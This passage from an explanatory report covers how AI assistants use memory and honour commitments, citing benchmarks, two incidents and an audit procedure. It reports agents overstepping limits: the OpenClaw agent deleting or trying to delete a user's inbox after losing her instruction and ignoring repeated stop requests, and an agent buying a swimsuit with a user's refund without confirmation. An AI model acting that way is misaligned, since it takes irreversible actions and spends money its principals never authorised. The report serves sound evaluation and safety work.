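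Two earlier benchmarks suggest that memory itself causes part of the problem. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without memory on 1,700 cases where personal details were unnecessary, misleading or repetitive. Adding memory lowered their scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. A developer who chooses a memory system by recall alone may get one that is worse at avoiding unnecessary personalisation. With GPT-4o mini, MemOS had the best recall, answering 77.9% of questions about past conversations correctly, compared with 48.7% for a simpler search system. But it scored only 41.9 for avoiding unnecessary personalisation, while the simpler system scored 56.0.

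*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 200 cases in which memories from one part of a person's life have no bearing on a request about another. The median failure rate among 18 models was 53%. The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and requests that made models fail, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. Another 100 cases require the model to use its memories, to catch models that ignore them. GPT-5.2 was the best at leaving out irrelevant memories and Claude Opus 4.5 was the best at using relevant ones, so a model's error rate on one set of cases is not a good guide to its rate on the other.

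These benchmarks mostly test preferences and personal facts, but an assistant should be slower to set aside a commitment than a preference. When money is short, it can sensibly disregard its principal's taste for hand-poured coffee, but it shouldn't disregard the principal's promise to Ben for the same reason. A developer who trains an assistant to set preferences aside should therefore check that the training hasn't also made it more willing to break promises.

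### Instructions lost in real use

In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw lost an instruction from its user, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. She had connected it to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox and that she had to run to her computer to stop it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it tried to delete her emails.

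Yue's explanation, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, is that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep working on it. The shortened version left out her instruction. Screenshots show her telling the agent to stop three times in three minutes while it kept issuing commands.

The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but that inbox was too small to make the conversation long enough for compaction, so the trial couldn't have revealed the fault. In most of the failures that Zhu and Yuan studied, the model could still recall the rule, whereas here its text was probably gone. Storing the instruction outside the conversation would have kept it available. A separate program that blocked every deletion until Yue approved it would have been safer still, because it would have worked even if the model ignored the instruction.

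An unwanted purchase is closer to Ana's case, though the evidence is weaker. A short Ukrainian news item, InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), describes a user who asked an agent only to find a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent ordered one, paid for it with her refund and skipped the usual confirmation step. InternetUA took the story from another site and doesn't name the agent or the amount. If the story is accurate, the agent treated the user's refund as money it could spend.

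### How to audit an assistant

A developer, or a company that plans to let an assistant make bookings for its staff, can test it in a copy of the real system where it can't spend money:

1. Choose commitments of each kind, including budgets, appointments, policies and promises. Put the evidence for each one where the assistant would normally find it, and write a request that doesn't mention it.
2. Give each case a control that differs only in the commitment. The principal might have cancelled it, or the other person might have released her. Ask two people who haven't seen the assistant's answers which option is right in each case, and drop the cases they disagree on.
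3. Run each request once with the evidence removed. If the assistant doesn't choose the option that would break the commitment, that option isn't tempting enough, and passing the case will prove little.
4. Run the cases with as many messages, appointments and emails as a real user has. Place some commitments months back, and let the conversation grow long enough for the software to shorten it.
5. Score what the assistant books, not what it says it remembers. Repeat each case several times, because the same assistant may choose differently on another run.
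6. Record three rates: wrongly admitted options as a share of the cases with a commitment, wrongly excluded options as a share of the controls, and questions as a share of each.
7. For each wrongly admitted option, give the assistant the commitment directly and run the case again. If it now books the right train, it had failed to save or find the commitment. If it still books the wrong one, it had failed to apply it.

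The developer shouldn't average the first two rates. Suppose an assistant wrongly admits an option in 10% of the cases with a commitment and wrongly excludes one in 20% of the controls. Half of the audit's cases are controls, so the assistant's overall error rate is 15%. In real use, perhaps only 100 out of 1,000 bookings involve an unstated commitment. The assistant would then break ten commitments and rule out a good option 180 times, so the principal would mostly experience it as too strict.

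The audit also needs more cases when a mistake would do more harm. If an assistant makes no mistakes in 100 independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. To be reasonably confident that it misses fewer than one school run in 100, a developer would need about 300 independent cases with no misses. Repeating the same ten cases 30 times doesn't meet that requirement, because an assistant that handles those ten well may still fail on an eleventh. A smaller audit may be enough for coffee orders, where a mistake does little harm and the user will notice it.
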